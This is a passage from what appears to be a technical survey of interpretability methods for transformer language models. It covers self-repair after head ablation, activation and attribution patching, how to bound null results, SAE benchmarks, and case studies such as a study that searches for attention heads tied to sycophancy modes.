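Here it equals −0.6 − (−2.0) = 1.4, so the rest of the model made up for 70% of the loss. An analyst who saw only the 0.6 would underestimate the head's direct contribution by that same 70%. If the repair were complete, the measured effect would be zero.

This calculation assumes that the replacement activation has no direct effect. If it added 0.3 to the logit, the head's direct effect would have changed by −1.7 and the self-repair would be 1.1. The result is also a net figure, because some later components might contribute 1.9 more to the logit while others, which relied on the removed head, contribute 0.5 less.

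Wang and colleagues first noticed this behaviour in 2022, when they ablated the name movers and other heads took over. In 2023, McGrath and colleagues named it the "Hydra effect". They ablated whole layers and tested only on factual statements, so it was unclear how far the effect extended to single heads or ordinary text.

Rushing and Nanda ablated individual heads on text from the Pile, using models of several sizes and families. When they ablated a head in a later layer, the rest of the model often compensated for the loss, an effect called self-repair. The compensation was usually incomplete and varied greatly from one token to the next. On some tokens it exceeded the head's original contribution, so the model predicted the correct token more strongly without the head. Because self-repair varies this much, analysts can't correct an ablation result by multiplying it by a fixed factor.

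Part of the repair comes from *LayerNorm*, which divides the residual stream by a factor proportional to its length before the final matrix computes the logits. Removing a head often shortens the stream, so LayerNorm divides by a smaller number and everything that remains gets larger. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this accounts for perhaps 30% of self-repair.

In the example above, suppose the right answer's logit was 12 before the ablation. Removing the head's contribution of 2.0 would lower it to 10. If LayerNorm then scales up the remainder by 4%, the logit becomes 10.4, so LayerNorm has restored 0.4 of the 1.4 logits. Later attention heads and MLP layers restore the other 1.0. Because LayerNorm can restore some of the logit by itself, even a head in the last layer, with only LayerNorm after it, can seem less important than it is.

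The logit difference is less sensitive to this rescaling because it is usually much smaller than the logit itself. If a head contributes 2.0 of a logit difference of 3.5, removing it leaves 1.5, and increasing that by 4% restores only 0.06.

### Repair without a spare copy

Self-repair can happen even when no other component can do the lost one's job. For example, some MLP neurons normally erase part of what earlier components wrote, and stop when there is nothing to erase. Attention heads can do something similar through *copy suppression*. In *Copy Suppression* (2024), McDougall, Conmy and colleagues studied this in head 7 of layer 10 in GPT-2 small. That head is one of the negative heads in the IOI circuit, which make the right answer less likely.

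Copy suppression occurs in the text "All's fair in love and", where earlier components predict "love" again because the word is already in the sentence. The head then attends back to "love" and lowers its logit, which makes the correct continuation, "war", more likely. McDougall and colleagues found that copy suppression explained 76.9% of the head's effect on ordinary text.

On IOI prompts, the same head suppresses the correct name, which the name movers copy. If a researcher ablates the name movers, the head has less to suppress. Suppose the name movers add 2.5 logits and a negative head subtracts 1.5. If ablating the name movers shrinks that suppression to 0.5, the net loss is 1.5 logits rather than 2.5, even though no other head has taken over the copying.

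McDougall and colleagues attributed 39% of the self-repair on this task to the two negative heads. Backup heads respond differently, attending less to a name when the name movers are already copying it. Ablating the name movers therefore makes the backup heads attend to the name more and copy it themselves.

Gong and colleagues measured how much each group of heads contributed directly to the logit difference before and after they removed the name movers:

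| Heads | Intact model | Name movers removed | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three name movers | 2.52 | 0 | −2.52 |
| Eight backup heads | 0.57 | 1.68 | +1.11 |
| Other 133 heads | −0.77 | 0.39 | +1.16 |

The backup heads, which Gong and colleagues credit with preserving the behaviour, made up for slightly less of the loss than the other 133 heads, which include both negative heads. This is what copy suppression would predict, and it means a search for backup heads alone would miss about half of the repair.

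The 39% figure applies to one task in one small model. McDougall and colleagues also found copy-suppression heads in Llama-2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, but these heads were weaker, and the mechanism behind the IOI result did not carry over to those models.

### Conditional co-ablation

*Conditional co-ablation*, or CoAx, is Gong and colleagues' method for finding components that become important only after others have gone. The analyst supplies a primary set S, such as the three name movers, and ablates every other component twice, once with S in place and once with S removed. The score for a component u is

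*growth(u) = size of u's effect without S − size of u's effect with S*

The size of an effect is the average squared change in the logits, weighted by the intact model's output probabilities and ignoring any shift that all the logits share. A component whose effect is the same size in both conditions shows zero growth, however important it is. On IOI, the effects of the documented backup heads grew by 0.076 on average, while those of other heads grew by about zero.

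Gong and colleagues prove that comparing the two conditions can be necessary. In the either-or example, neither ablating B nor slightly changing its activation affects the output while A works. An irrelevant component with the same activation would give the same results, so no score that measures one component at a time in the intact model can distinguish it from B. Patching could still distinguish them if the corrupted prompt disables both A and B.

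They tested whether the method ranked the eight documented backups above the other 133 candidate heads. Their main measure was *ROC-AUC*, the probability that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen other head. A random ranking has an ROC-AUC of 0.5.

| Ranking method | ROC-AUC |
|---|---|
| CoAx | 0.941 |
| Size of effect with the name movers removed | 0.758 |
| Best score from the intact model | 0.665 |
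| CoAx with a different primary set, matched on damage and depth | 0.40 |

The low result for the matched sets shows that the backups don't respond to just any damage of similar size. CoAx also takes little compute, because it needs only 283 ablated runs for the 141 candidates, each over the same batch of prompts.

But the ROC-AUC is high partly because many heads are easy to rule out. Only four of the eight backups were among the top eight heads, and about six were in the top 20. Dividing the two effects instead of subtracting them worked better, with a ROC-AUC of 0.984 and all eight backups in the top 20. Gong and colleagues kept subtraction as the default, partly because division is unstable when the intact effect is close to zero.

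To test whether the top eight CoAx heads took part in the repair, Gong and colleagues removed the name movers and held the eight heads at their original outputs so they couldn't respond. This lowered the logit difference by 0.90, compared with 0.57 for the documented backups and 0.27 for random heads. The result for random heads varied widely between prompt samples, but the CoAx heads clearly contribute to the repair.

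Evidence from other mechanisms is weaker. Gong and colleagues measured repair by holding one head at a time at its original output, and the rank correlation between this measure and the CoAx score averaged only 0.123 across four groups of primary heads. CoAx also can't be used to choose the primary set, and because it squares the changes, a component that becomes harmful could get a high score.

The labels in the main test are also uncertain. Wang and colleagues chose the eight backups using a somewhat arbitrary threshold, and only four of them behaved much like name movers. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that three of these four had about the same effect whether or not the name movers were present. For example, ablating head 10 in layer 10 caused a drop of about 0.1 logits in both conditions. The effect of head 2 in layer 10, another documented backup, grew as expected from 0.05 to 0.31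 when the name movers were absent.

The two studies don't strictly contradict each other. Vaidyanathan and colleagues replaced activations with values from other prompts and measured the logit difference, while Gong and colleagues replaced them with zeros and measured changes across the whole vocabulary. Recovering Wang and colleagues' list is also not the same as finding all the components that work as backups and only those.

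Removing other components first can also create a false null. Induction heads, which continue repeated sequences, help the IOI circuit detect the repeated name and pass that information to the S-inhibition heads. Ablating induction head 5 in layer 5 normally causes a drop of 1.08 logits, but only about 0.58 once S-inhibition head 6 in layer 8 has been removed. The primary set should therefore contain components that might do the same job as the candidate, not ones that the candidate acts through.

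### Why patching mixes a component with its surroundings

Noising and denoising make the same change to a component in different surroundings. Write *h* for the component's output on the clean prompt and *h′* for its output on the corrupted prompt. Write *r* and *r′* for everything that reaches later layers by other routes in the two runs. If *Y(r, h)* is the model's final score, the two effects are

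*noising effect = Y(r, h) − Y(r, h′)*

*denoising effect = Y(r′, h) − Y(r′, h′)*

The difference between them is the *interaction effect*:

*interaction = Y(r, h) − Y(r, h′) − Y(r′, h) + Y(r′, h′)*

The noising effect is therefore the denoising effect plus the interaction. Vaidyanathan and colleagues call the denoising effect "pure" because everything outside the component starts from its corrupted value, so clean activity elsewhere does not contribute to the effect.

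If later layers only added the two inputs, the score would be *f(r) + g(h)*. Both effects would equal *g(h) − g(h′)*, and the interaction would be zero. But transformers contain steps that combine inputs in other ways, such as attention and LayerNorm, so the interaction is usually not zero.

In the either-or case, an interaction can hide a component. Let each input be 1 when clean and 0 when corrupted, and let the score be *r + h − rh*, which is 1 if either input is 1. The denoising effect is 1 and the interaction is −1, so the noising effect is zero. If both inputs are needed, the score is *rh*, the denoising effect is zero, and the interaction and noising effect are both 1.

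Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured these quantities on 1,000 pairs of IOI prompts, with corrupted prompts that contained three unrelated names:

| Head in GPT-2 small | Role | Denoising effect | Interaction | Noising effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 9, head 9 | Name mover | 2.575 | −2.281 | 0.294 |
| Layer 9, head 6 | Name mover | 1.085 | −1.558 | −0.473 |
| Layer 3, head 0 | Duplicate token | 0.000 | 0.544 | 0.544 |
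| Layer 5, head 5 | Induction | 0.020 | 1.062 | 1.082 |

Head 6 in layer 9 had the second-largest denoising effect of all 144 heads but ranked 142nd by noising effect. A researcher who kept only the heads with the largest noising effects would discard it. Ranking by denoising effect would discard the duplicate token head. The corrupted prompts probably explain these differences, because they contain no repetition and don't include the right name to copy.

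A noising effect of zero can therefore mean that the component does nothing, or that its own contribution and the interaction cancel. Measuring the denoising effect separates these cases. But a component can matter even when its noising effect, denoising effect and interaction are all zero, as they are for B in the earlier example with A, B and C. The interaction that matters there involves B and C, and the researcher has to remove both to see it.

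Interactions tend to be smaller when the two prompts are more alike, because both the component and its surroundings change less. On IOI in GPT-2 small, the rank correlation between noising and denoising effects was 0.919 when the corrupted prompt only swapped the names, but 0.509 when it used unrelated names. In GPT-2 medium, the correlation was 0.15 when the corrupted prompt used unrelated names.

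Even with similar prompts, patching can miss an important component. With swapped names, none of the four induction heads in the IOI circuit ranked among the top 26 heads by noising effect, probably because both prompts repeat a name and the patch leaves that repetition unchanged. Noising and denoising can give matching results because neither tests what the component does.

An average effect can also be near zero because positive and negative effects on different prompts cancel out. S-inhibition head 6 in layer 8 had an average denoising effect of −0.02, but the published confidence interval implies a standard deviation of about 0.32 across prompts. The patch must have helped on some prompts and hurt on others, so the distribution of effects is more informative than the average alone.

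### When a fast estimate misses the effect

Running a separate patch for every component is slow in a large model. *Attribution patching* estimates all the effects from a gradient, which gives the rate at which the output changes as each activation changes:

*estimated effect = gradient × (replacement activation − original activation)*

The estimate is exact if the output changes at a constant rate between the two activations, but it can be badly wrong otherwise. Suppose the model's loss is *a²*, the original activation *a* is 0.1 and the replacement is −1. The gradient at 0.1 is 0.2, so the estimated change in loss is 0.2 × (−1.1) = −0.22, an improvement. The loss actually rises by 1 − 0.01 = 0.99.

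The method works better in some studies than in others. *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* compared it with full activation patching in Llama-3.1-70B, on an abstract pattern-completion task. The two methods' scores had a correlation of 0.983, and 19 of their top 20 heads were the same.

In *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, McCann (2026) found no consistent correlation between estimated and measured effects in tiny transformers trained on nested brackets. Across five training runs, the correlations were −0.632, −0.218, −0.194, 0.110 and 0.585. In Pythia-70M, the correlation was 0.05, and the estimates were 10 to 100 times too small. An analyst relying on these estimates could mistake important parts of the model for irrelevant ones.

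McCann attributes the failure to training that has nearly converged, which makes the gradient of the loss small and noisy. This can't be the whole explanation, since the method worked well in Llama-3.1-70B, which is also fully trained. The size of the intervention probably matters too. McCann ablated whole blocks of Pythia-70M, which has only six, whereas the Llama study patched single heads out of 5,120. The studies also used different scores, the loss in one and the probability of the right answer in the other.

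The negative correlations are weak evidence that the estimates systematically run in the wrong direction. Each tiny model had only ten components, so even the correlation of −0.632 has an approximate 95% interval from −0.90 to almost zero. Pythia-70M has only six blocks, so its interval runs from about −0.8 to 0.8. The evidence that the approximation failed is much stronger, because a good approximation would have given correlations close to 1 in every model.

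*Integrated gradients*, the averaging that EAP-IG uses, reduces the error. With 32 points between the original and replacement activations, McCann's correlations rose above 0.9995 in the tiny models and to 0.98 in Pythia-70M. It follows from calculus that the result equals the measured effect with enough points. But McCann calculated the 32 gradients separately for each component, which takes more computation than ablating the component once, so this version helps diagnose the approximation but doesn't save time.

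Even a perfect approximation to single-component ablation would give the same false nulls as the ablation. In the either-or case, as long as A works, B's gradient is zero at every point between B's original value and its replacement. Gradient scores can still help if the analyst calculates them both with and without A. When Gong and colleagues did this for the IOI name movers, the ROC-AUC of their best gradient score rose from 0.665 in the intact model to 0.938 for the difference between the two conditions.

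A high overall correlation is also weak evidence that estimates near zero are accurate, because a few heads with large effects can dominate it. Before treating low-scoring components as unimportant, researchers should run full ablations on a random sample of them. If some turn out to have large effects, the estimates can't support a null result for the rest.

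## When a null result says something about a class of components

Many negative claims in interpretability concern a whole class of components, for example that attention heads do not carry a certain computation. The experiments behind them test particular components on particular prompts. Four premises connect "we found no effect" to "components of this class do not do this", and each is open to an objection:

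| Premise | Objection | Evidence that would meet it |
|---|---|---|
| Validity: the run met its preconditions | The intervention missed its target, or the model lacked the behaviour | Checks fixed before the run, with failed runs recorded separately |
| Sensitivity: the method detects effects of this kind | It might find nothing even in a component that does the job | A known case with the same kind of component and the same kind of prompt |
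| Size: the result excludes any effect large enough to matter | The sample was too small to tell | An interval that lies wholly within a limit chosen in advance |
| Coverage: the tests reached the whole class, including joint action | An untested component, or several tested ones together, might do it | Tests of every component or a random sample, and tests of groups |

The argument needs all four. Running a thousand prompts does not correct for a hook in the wrong place, and a flawless test of one head in GPT-2 small provides little evidence about the other 143.

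### Moving a computation between prompts

Quirke asked whether attention heads carry a computation in a form that works in other prompts. If a head carries the instruction to add, copying its activation into a subtraction prompt should make the model add. Quirke calls this cross-prompt transfer and distinguishes it from three weaker kinds of evidence: removing the head worsens the model's performance, a simple classifier can read the task from the head's activation, and restoring the activation recovers the lost performance.

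The study used three instruction-tuned models with 7 to 8 billion parameters (Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Mistral) and five prompt families: arithmetic, comparisons, properties of digits, dates and clock times. Quirke screened the heads for all 15 combinations of model and prompt family, but ran the full transfer test with matched controls for only about eight of them.

Clock times in Qwen looked like a promising case. The prompts asked what time it would be some hours before or after a given time. Zeroing the five selected heads lowered the log-probability of the right answer by 1.875 nats, compared with at most 0.486 on any other family. Quirke then zeroed only the leading head and restored its normal output at either the prompt's positions or the answer's. Restoring it at the prompt's positions recovered 82% of the lost log-probability, compared with 6% at the answer's positions. The head therefore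 affected the answer mostly while the model was reading the prompt, which is when a head that selects the operation would need to act.

Quirke next copied the head's activation from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt. The log-probability of the addition prompt's answer rose by 1.209 nats, making that answer more than three times as probable. In a control where both prompts asked for the same operation, the source's answer rose by 1.338 nats, so the first increase does not show that the patch transferred addition. Other candidate answers also rose, including impossible ones, and Quirke concludes that the patch moved general information about the source prompt.

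The head's output unsurprisingly carries general information about the prompt's tokens and their positions, because the head is in Qwen's first layer and can read nothing else. The comparison also does not rule out a small effect specific to addition, because Quirke's head-transfer results lack formal intervals.

Other heads gave clearer nulls:

| Model and task | Head | Share of damage repaired at prompt positions | Change in source answer after transfer (nats) |
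|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, digits | Layer 0, head 5 | 1.00 | +0.001 |
| Llama, comparisons | Layer 8, head 11 | 0.95 | −0.21 |
| Llama, comparisons | Layer 6, head 4 | 1.04 | −0.02 |
| Mistral, dates | Layer 25, head 12 | 1.02 | +0.001 |

Quirke lists six heads and two sets of five heads whose activations repaired most of the damage at the prompt's positions, but none of them transferred a computation cleanly. The classifier results add little to the case for these heads, because classifiers identified the prompt family at least as well from randomly chosen heads in the same layers.

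### What the positive controls cover

These nulls could mean that the heads hold no portable instruction, or that copying activations cannot transfer one. Quirke ran two positive controls to tell which.

The first used a *function vector*, a direction that researchers compute from examples of a task and add to a model's activations to make it do that task. When the prompt did not say which comparison to make, adding the vector raised Qwen's success rate from 0.267 to 0.800. When the prompt explicitly asked for the opposite comparison, the success rate stayed at zero. The method can therefore supply a missing instruction, but the head-transfer test is harder because the new instruction has to override one already in the prompt.

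For the second control, Quirke trained a two-layer transformer three times to add and subtract single digits, keeping only the last digit of the result. All three models learned the task perfectly, but only one stored the choice of operation in a compact state that Quirke could swap between prompts. Swapping it raised the rate of switched answers from 0.04 to 0.94, compared with 0.33 for the strongest random direction of the same size. The other two models had no compact state to recover, so Quirke counts them as inconclusive rather than as failures of the method.

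Both controls worked on directions in the residual stream, and the only successful override was in a toy model. Neither involved an attention head overriding an explicit instruction in a full-sized model, so the sensitivity premise is unproven for the head-transfer results.

Coverage is also incomplete, since about seven combinations never had the full test and Quirke did not test MLP layers in the main experiment. The shortlist came from zero ablation, so a head with a working backup could have carried the operation without being selected. For these reasons, Quirke concludes only that some of the four kinds of evidence can be present without the others, not that portable instructions are generally absent.

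The experiment with composed sums from the first section comes closer to a usable negative result. With the direction added, Qwen gave the answer for the other inner operation in 0 of 32 trials each way for (a ± b) × c, and in 0 of 32 for (a ± b) + c. The upper limit on the success rate was 0.109, below the 0.30 that Quirke set in advance as an effect worth detecting.

The validity gates make this null result more informative than one without them, since they rule out an injection that broke the model or never reached the output. But for the multiplication form, the injection changed the output strongly one way and barely at all in reverse. Quirke also had no positive control at the same layer. The result limits how large an effect adding this direction at that layer could have, but Qwen could still represent the choice of operation in another form. The Llama version failed its checks before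 Quirke injected anything.

### How much a zero rules out

If each trial succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of no successes in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper end of the usual two-sided 95% interval is the value of p at which that chance falls to 2.5%:

*upper limit = 1 − 0.025^(1/n)*

| Trials without a success | Highest success rate still plausible |
|---|---|
| 1 | 97.5% |
| 8 | 36.9% |
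| 30 | 11.6% |
| 32 | 10.9% |
| 300 | 1.2% |

Zero successes in 30 trials are therefore consistent with a success rate as high as about 12%. With zero successes in 300 trials, this upper limit falls to about 1.2%. With one success in 30, it would be 17%. Some papers use a one-sided 95% limit, which is lower, at 9.5% for zero successes in 30 trials and 1.0% for zero in 300, so papers need to state which limit they report.

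The calculation assumes the trials are independent. If 30 trials consist of ten prompts, each run three times with the same output, there are ten independent results and the limit is 31%. The calculation also covers only the event the analyst counted. An intervention that doubled the probability of the other answer without changing the model's answer would still score zero.

For effects on a continuous scale, analysts can set an *equivalence margin*, the largest effect they are willing to treat as negligible. A negative result then requires the whole interval to lie inside the margin. Suppose the margin for removing a head is 0.05 nats in either direction:

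| Estimated effect | 95% interval | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | −0.08 to 0.12 | Inconclusive |
| 0.01 | −0.02 to 0.04 | Negligible |
| 0.03 | 0.02 to 0.04 | Negligible, though not zero |

A standard significance test would classify the first two results as "not significant" and the third as "significant". It tests whether an effect of zero is plausible, so we need the margin to judge whether an important effect is plausible.

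Analysts should choose the margin before seeing the results and give a reason for it, such as a fraction of the effect of a component known to matter. Quirke's margin of 0.30 is lenient. An analyst who cares about a direction that switches one answer in twenty would need 72 consecutive failures to exclude that rate.

Showing that each component's effect falls within a margin does not show that their combined effect does. If each of GPT-2 small's 144 heads had an effect of 0.05 nats and the effects simply added up, the combined effect of removing them all would be 7.2 nats. Testing only a sample adds further uncertainty. If an analyst tested 30 of the heads at random and none had the effect, as many as 14 of the 144 could still have it, at the same level of confidence. Quirke's heads were not a random sample, so this calculation doesn't apply to them.

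Joint effects are the hardest to cover because the number of possible groups grows quickly with the number of components. A practical check is to change all the heads in a layer, or the whole class, at once. A null result for the group is still not conclusive, since one component's effect can cancel another's.

### SAE features against ordinary dimensions

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) report in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, that SAE features were no better than the ordinary dimensions of a model's activations for locating known variables. Their test starts from a hypothesis about the model's algorithm, for example, that it adds by carrying a one. They run the model on "17+25=" but replace the features thought to hold the carry with their values from "30+47=", where nothing is carried. If those features hold the carry, the answer should change from 42 to 32. The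 score is the percentage of cases in which the model's output matches the hypothesis's prediction.

A learned mask chose which SAE features or ordinary dimensions to replace. For comparison, Mueller and colleagues also used distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns new directions for each variable. These are some of the average scores across layers:

| Variable | Model | Ordinary dimensions | SAE features | DAS |
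|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position of the right option (science questions) | Llama-3.1 8B | 69 | 55 | 74 |
| Letter of the right option (colour questions) | Gemma-2 2B | 89 | 76 | 95 |
| A city's continent | Gemma-2 2B | 63 | 64 | 75 |
| A city's language | Llama-3.1 8B | 57 | 48 | 60 |
| The carried one in addition | Gemma-2 2B | 33 | 32 | 31 |

SAE features scored lower than ordinary dimensions in 14 of the 16 comparisons, matched them in one, and scored a point higher in one. The average gap was about six points. But when each method used its best layer, SAE features scored higher in four of the 16 comparisons, by up to five points.

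The last row of the table should not count for or against SAEs. Every method performed at chance on addition in Gemma, and Mueller and colleagues suggest that the model may not contain a carry variable, in which case no set of features could have located one.

DAS is a positive control for the rest of the benchmark. It beat ordinary dimensions in 14 of the 16 comparisons, so the test can detect a better choice of directions. Later entries to the benchmark support this. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* reports that one team made significant gains with low-dimensional and non-linear projections.

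But the comparison puts SAE features at a disadvantage. Mueller and colleagues kept the SAE's reconstruction error from the original prompt, so any part of the variable encoded in that error kept its old value. A mask over ordinary dimensions can replace any part of the activation. Selecting SAE features also means choosing from many more candidates, with only about 100 examples in the colour task, and the researchers did not search exhaustively for the best settings. The result is therefore fair evidence about SAEs as tools for this job, but weaker evidence about whether the features they did find are good.

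Small gaps need more care because some scores vary more between runs than others. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) audited SAEBench, a widely used set of tests, by scoring one public SAE five times with different random seeds. In SAEBench's version of the city task, a difference of 0.004 between two single runs would be reliable for one score, while another score needed a difference of 0.075. A gap of 0.01 could therefore be real or noise, depending on the score.

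Chanin also trained four variants of one SAE design, with three random seeds each. Only seven of 34 metrics distinguished the variants with confidence, and four of those measured reconstruction. At some settings, SAEs scored lower on two of the SAEBench tests as training went on. A tie between two SAEs on such a test is inconclusive, since the test might have missed a real improvement. For synthetic data, Chanin built an SAE from the true features as an ideal positive control, along with SAEs with random weights. Any metric that cannot distinguish the ideal SAE from the random ones is unsuitable for a claim that two SAEs are equally good.

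Mueller and colleagues tested only two public collections of SAEs, so their result doesn't cover SAEs as a class. In Korznikov and colleagues' artificial data, one type of SAE recovered nearly all the true features and another recovered almost none. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a similar experiment in which the same type recovered 98.4% of the features with 20 active at a time, but 23.4% with 50. They list four possible reasons for a failed search: the choice of activations, the constraints on the features, the training data, and the method of computing each feature's strength.

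Studies of other tasks also favour simpler methods. In one comparison that Lamsiyah and colleagues discuss, the task was to make a model answer in a chosen language. A direction computed from ordinary activations scored 84.5, and the SAE version scored 42.3. The two used different layers, so the gap cannot be attributed to the SAE alone. In text classification, SAE features lost part of their apparent advantage when researchers used a stronger method to combine information from ordinary activations across tokens.

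Supporters of SAEs reply that such tests don't measure what SAEs are for. *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2025) defends them as a way to find concepts that nobody has specified, whereas Mueller and colleagues looked for variables defined in advance. This is a reasonable defence of SAEs for exploration, but it does not refute the benchmark result, and Mueller and colleagues limit their conclusion to known variables. Their result comes close to a bounded negative for these SAEs on the multiple-choice tasks, where most gaps were eight points or more, but is mostly inconclusive on the city task.

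### Modes of sycophancy without dedicated heads

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with users at the expense of accuracy. Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, divide it into three modes: agreeing out of warmth, flattering someone to win approval, and yielding to avoid conflict. They induced each mode in Gemma-2-9B with a persona description, using the same 948 social situations for all three.

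Jain and colleagues looked for attention heads dedicated to a single mode (warmth, flattery or conflict avoidance). They zeroed 96 heads one at a time and measured how much the model's output probabilities changed. They counted a head as selective for a mode if removing it changed the output at least 1.5 times as much in that mode as it did on average in the other two. By this rule, 26 heads were selective for warmth and none for flattery or conflict avoidance. They conclude that only warmth has dedicated heads and that the other two modes use shared ones.

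The 26 heads show that the method can find selectivity, but the rule makes it much easier to find for warmth. For the six heads that Jain and colleagues list in layer 22, the changes, measured as KL divergence, add up to 0.052 for warmth, 0.026 for flattery and 0.037 for conflict avoidance. Together, these heads would pass the cutoff for warmth with a ratio of 1.65, while their ratio for flattery is 0.58. If other heads follow this pattern, a head would have to be about 2.6 times as specialised in flattery as a typical one to reach the cutoff. Dividing each head's effect on a mode by the average effect for that mode would remove this imbalance.

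The score may also miss much of what distinguishes the modes. Jain and colleagues' other ablations measure only next-token prediction, and this one probably does too. In their published example, both the flattering and the conflict-avoiding replies begin with "That", so a head that adds compliments later in the reply might not affect the score.

Joint ablations further weaken the conclusion about single heads. When Jain and colleagues removed ten high-priority heads together, the effect on flattery was 48% larger than the sum of the individual effects, and the effect on conflict avoidance was 27% larger. For warmth, it was about equal to the sum. The ratio of the warmth effect to the flattery effect fell from about 2.1 to 1.3. Some heads that matter for flattery may therefore show their full effect only when removed together.

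Jain and colleagues ran detailed tests on six of the 4,560 possible pairs among the 96 heads, all for warmth. Those heads come from six of the model's 42 layers, starting at layer 14, so the study left out about six in seven of the model's heads. They acknowledge that they tested only one model.

The result shows only that none of these 96 heads, removed one at a time, passed this cutoff for flattery or conflict avoidance. It leaves open whether those modes have dedicated heads. A better test would cover every layer, score whole replies, adjust for each mode's overall sensitivity, and remove candidate heads in groups.

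### Co-activation clusters in a mixture-of-experts model

A *mixture-of-experts* model replaces each MLP layer with many smaller networks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads* (Xu, 2026) tested whether heads that are active together form a circuit in one such model, OLMoE-1B-7B, and in two ordinary models with about a billion parameters each, OLMo and Pythia.

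For each prompt, Xu recorded whether each head's strongest attention weight was above or below that head's median, then grouped heads whose results tended to vary together. To validate a group, Xu zeroed all its heads and compared the damage with that from zeroing five random groups of the same size. Four groups from the ordinary models passed, two on made-up repeated sequences and two on natural text, but the one group from OLMoE failed.

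On natural text, the OLMoE groups had almost no relation to Xu's separate classification of the heads by what they attend to. Xu suspected that different routing patterns were hiding the structure and divided the prompts into four sets by their routing. In one set, agreement with the classification rose to 0.191, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Ten random divisions averaged 0.085, and none reached 0.191.

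The structure seemed real, but removing the resulting group of 22 heads lowered the model's loss by 0.647 nats on that set of prompts and by 1.245 nats on the others. Removing random groups lowered it by only 0.075 and 0.198 nats. Removing a working circuit should make predictions worse, so Xu concludes that the group fails the test, with an effect in the wrong direction.

The different scores complicate this conclusion. On the selected prompts, the right token's logit fell by 1.52, which counts as damage under Xu's criteria, although the paper describes the change as being in the wrong direction. The loss is the logarithm of the summed exponentials of all the logits, minus the right token's logit. For the loss to fall by 0.647 while that logit fell by 1.52, the first term must have fallen by about 2.17. The ablation therefore lowered competing tokens' logits more than the right token's.

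A raw logit is a poor main score, though Xu recommends it, because it can fall together with other tokens' logits and leave the loss almost unchanged. For the Pythia group of heads that passed on natural text, the correct token's logit fell by 3.00 but the loss rose by only 0.05, so nearly all of the fall was shared with other tokens. Pythia's accuracy also fell from 27.9% to 21.1%, which is better evidence that those heads matter.

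The fall in OLMoE's loss doesn't show that the 22 heads do nothing useful. Outside the selected set, the model's loss was already 7.65 nats, equivalent to a probability of about 1 in 2,100 for the right token. When a model is confidently wrong that often, any damage that makes it less confident can lower the loss. Random ablations also lowered the loss in both ordinary models on natural text. Accuracy barely changed when Xu removed the 22 heads. It fell by 1.7 percentage points on the selected prompts and rose by 1.2 on the others.

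The accuracy result has some weight, because Xu showed elsewhere that the same ablation can detect important heads in OLMoE. At several points in its training, removing the heads that attend to the first token lowered accuracy by five to nine standard deviations more than removing random heads. But those tests used earlier versions of the model. Zeroing might also affect mixture-of-experts models differently, as Xu acknowledges, and mean ablation would help check this.

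Some of the successes in the ordinary models are less secure than others. OLMo answered only 1% of the made-up sequences correctly before any ablation, so that test is weak evidence about how the model does the task. With five control groups, no comparison could reach a p-value below 1/6.

One failed group is far too little evidence to describe the class. By the earlier calculation, a single failed trial is compatible with a pass rate of up to 97.5%. Xu also did not run the more favourable test of ablating a group found from the made-up sequences in OLMoE, where agreement with the classification was 0.193, about the same as in the ordinary models. Xu makes no general claim about mixture-of-experts models and notes that other models, methods and ways of dividing the prompts might give different results.

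### Choosing a verdict

The four possible verdicts on a null result differ in what they allow a researcher to write:

| Verdict | When it applies | What the result supports | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invalid | The run failed a check | Nothing about the component | Quirke's Llama test with composed sums |
| Inconclusive | The run passed its checks, but the score could have missed the effect or the interval extends beyond the margin | "We did not find it" | Sycophancy heads; the OLMoE group |
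| Bounded negative | The run passed its checks, the score could register the effect, and the whole interval lies within the margin | "This intervention has no effect above this size on these prompts" | Quirke's direction in Qwen, where the injection clearly changed the output |
| Class-level negative | The result also has a positive control of the same kind, and the tests cover the class and its joint effects | "Components of this class do not do this, under these conditions" | Senthil Kumar's 11 small circuits in which no smaller subset could do the task |

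## What a valid measurement still does not establish

Suppose an experiment on the IOI task meets every precondition described so far, and ablating one head lowers the logit difference far more than ablating matched heads does. A researcher can then say that the head matters for these prompts. The ablation alone does not show that the head carries a name, copies it or belongs to "the" mechanism, though papers often make these claims.

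### From "it matters" to "it is the mechanism"

| Claim | What it adds | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| The component matters | Changing it changes the behaviour | An ablation or patch with matched controls |
| It carries certain information | Its activation varies with a fact about the prompt, and later components use that variation | Patches between prompts that differ only in that fact |
| It plays a certain role | It performs a particular operation on the information | Correct predictions of what else should change and what should not |
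| The circuit is the mechanism | The parts depend on each other as described, and no rival account fits as well | Tests of the links between parts, and of rival circuits |

If a name mover head's role is to copy whichever name it attends to, then making it attend to "John" should raise the logit for "John", but an ablation can't show whether this happens.

Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, found neurons that affect a model's answers but seem to carry no information about the particular question. Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, answered ten questions about capital cities by choosing between two lettered options. Zeroing 12 selected MLP neurons cut the logit difference between the right and wrong letters by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect. The result held for reworded questions and for ten new ones. But replacing the selected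 neurons' activations with those from a different capital question changed nothing, even when that question's right answer was the other letter. Their activations hardly vary between questions, with a typical deviation of 0.12 compared with a typical size of 2.53.

Later layers apparently rely on this near-constant output. Patching from prompts in another format would test whether the output carries something all these prompts share, such as that the answer is a letter.

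Yavuz also studied two-step questions, such as the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands, in three models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters. Patching 12 neurons from the first step ("which country?") made Qwen3-1.7B answer "France" instead of "Paris". Across the three models, the patched answer began with the intermediate step in 26 of 32 cases, and patching random neurons never changed which of the two answers the model preferred. This is better evidence that the neurons carry information, because the new answer came from the source question. But patching from an unrelated question also removed 85–92% of the typical preference for the right answer over the intermediate one, so part of the effect is disruption. Measuring how much the unrelated patch raises the logit for "France" by itself would show how large that part is.

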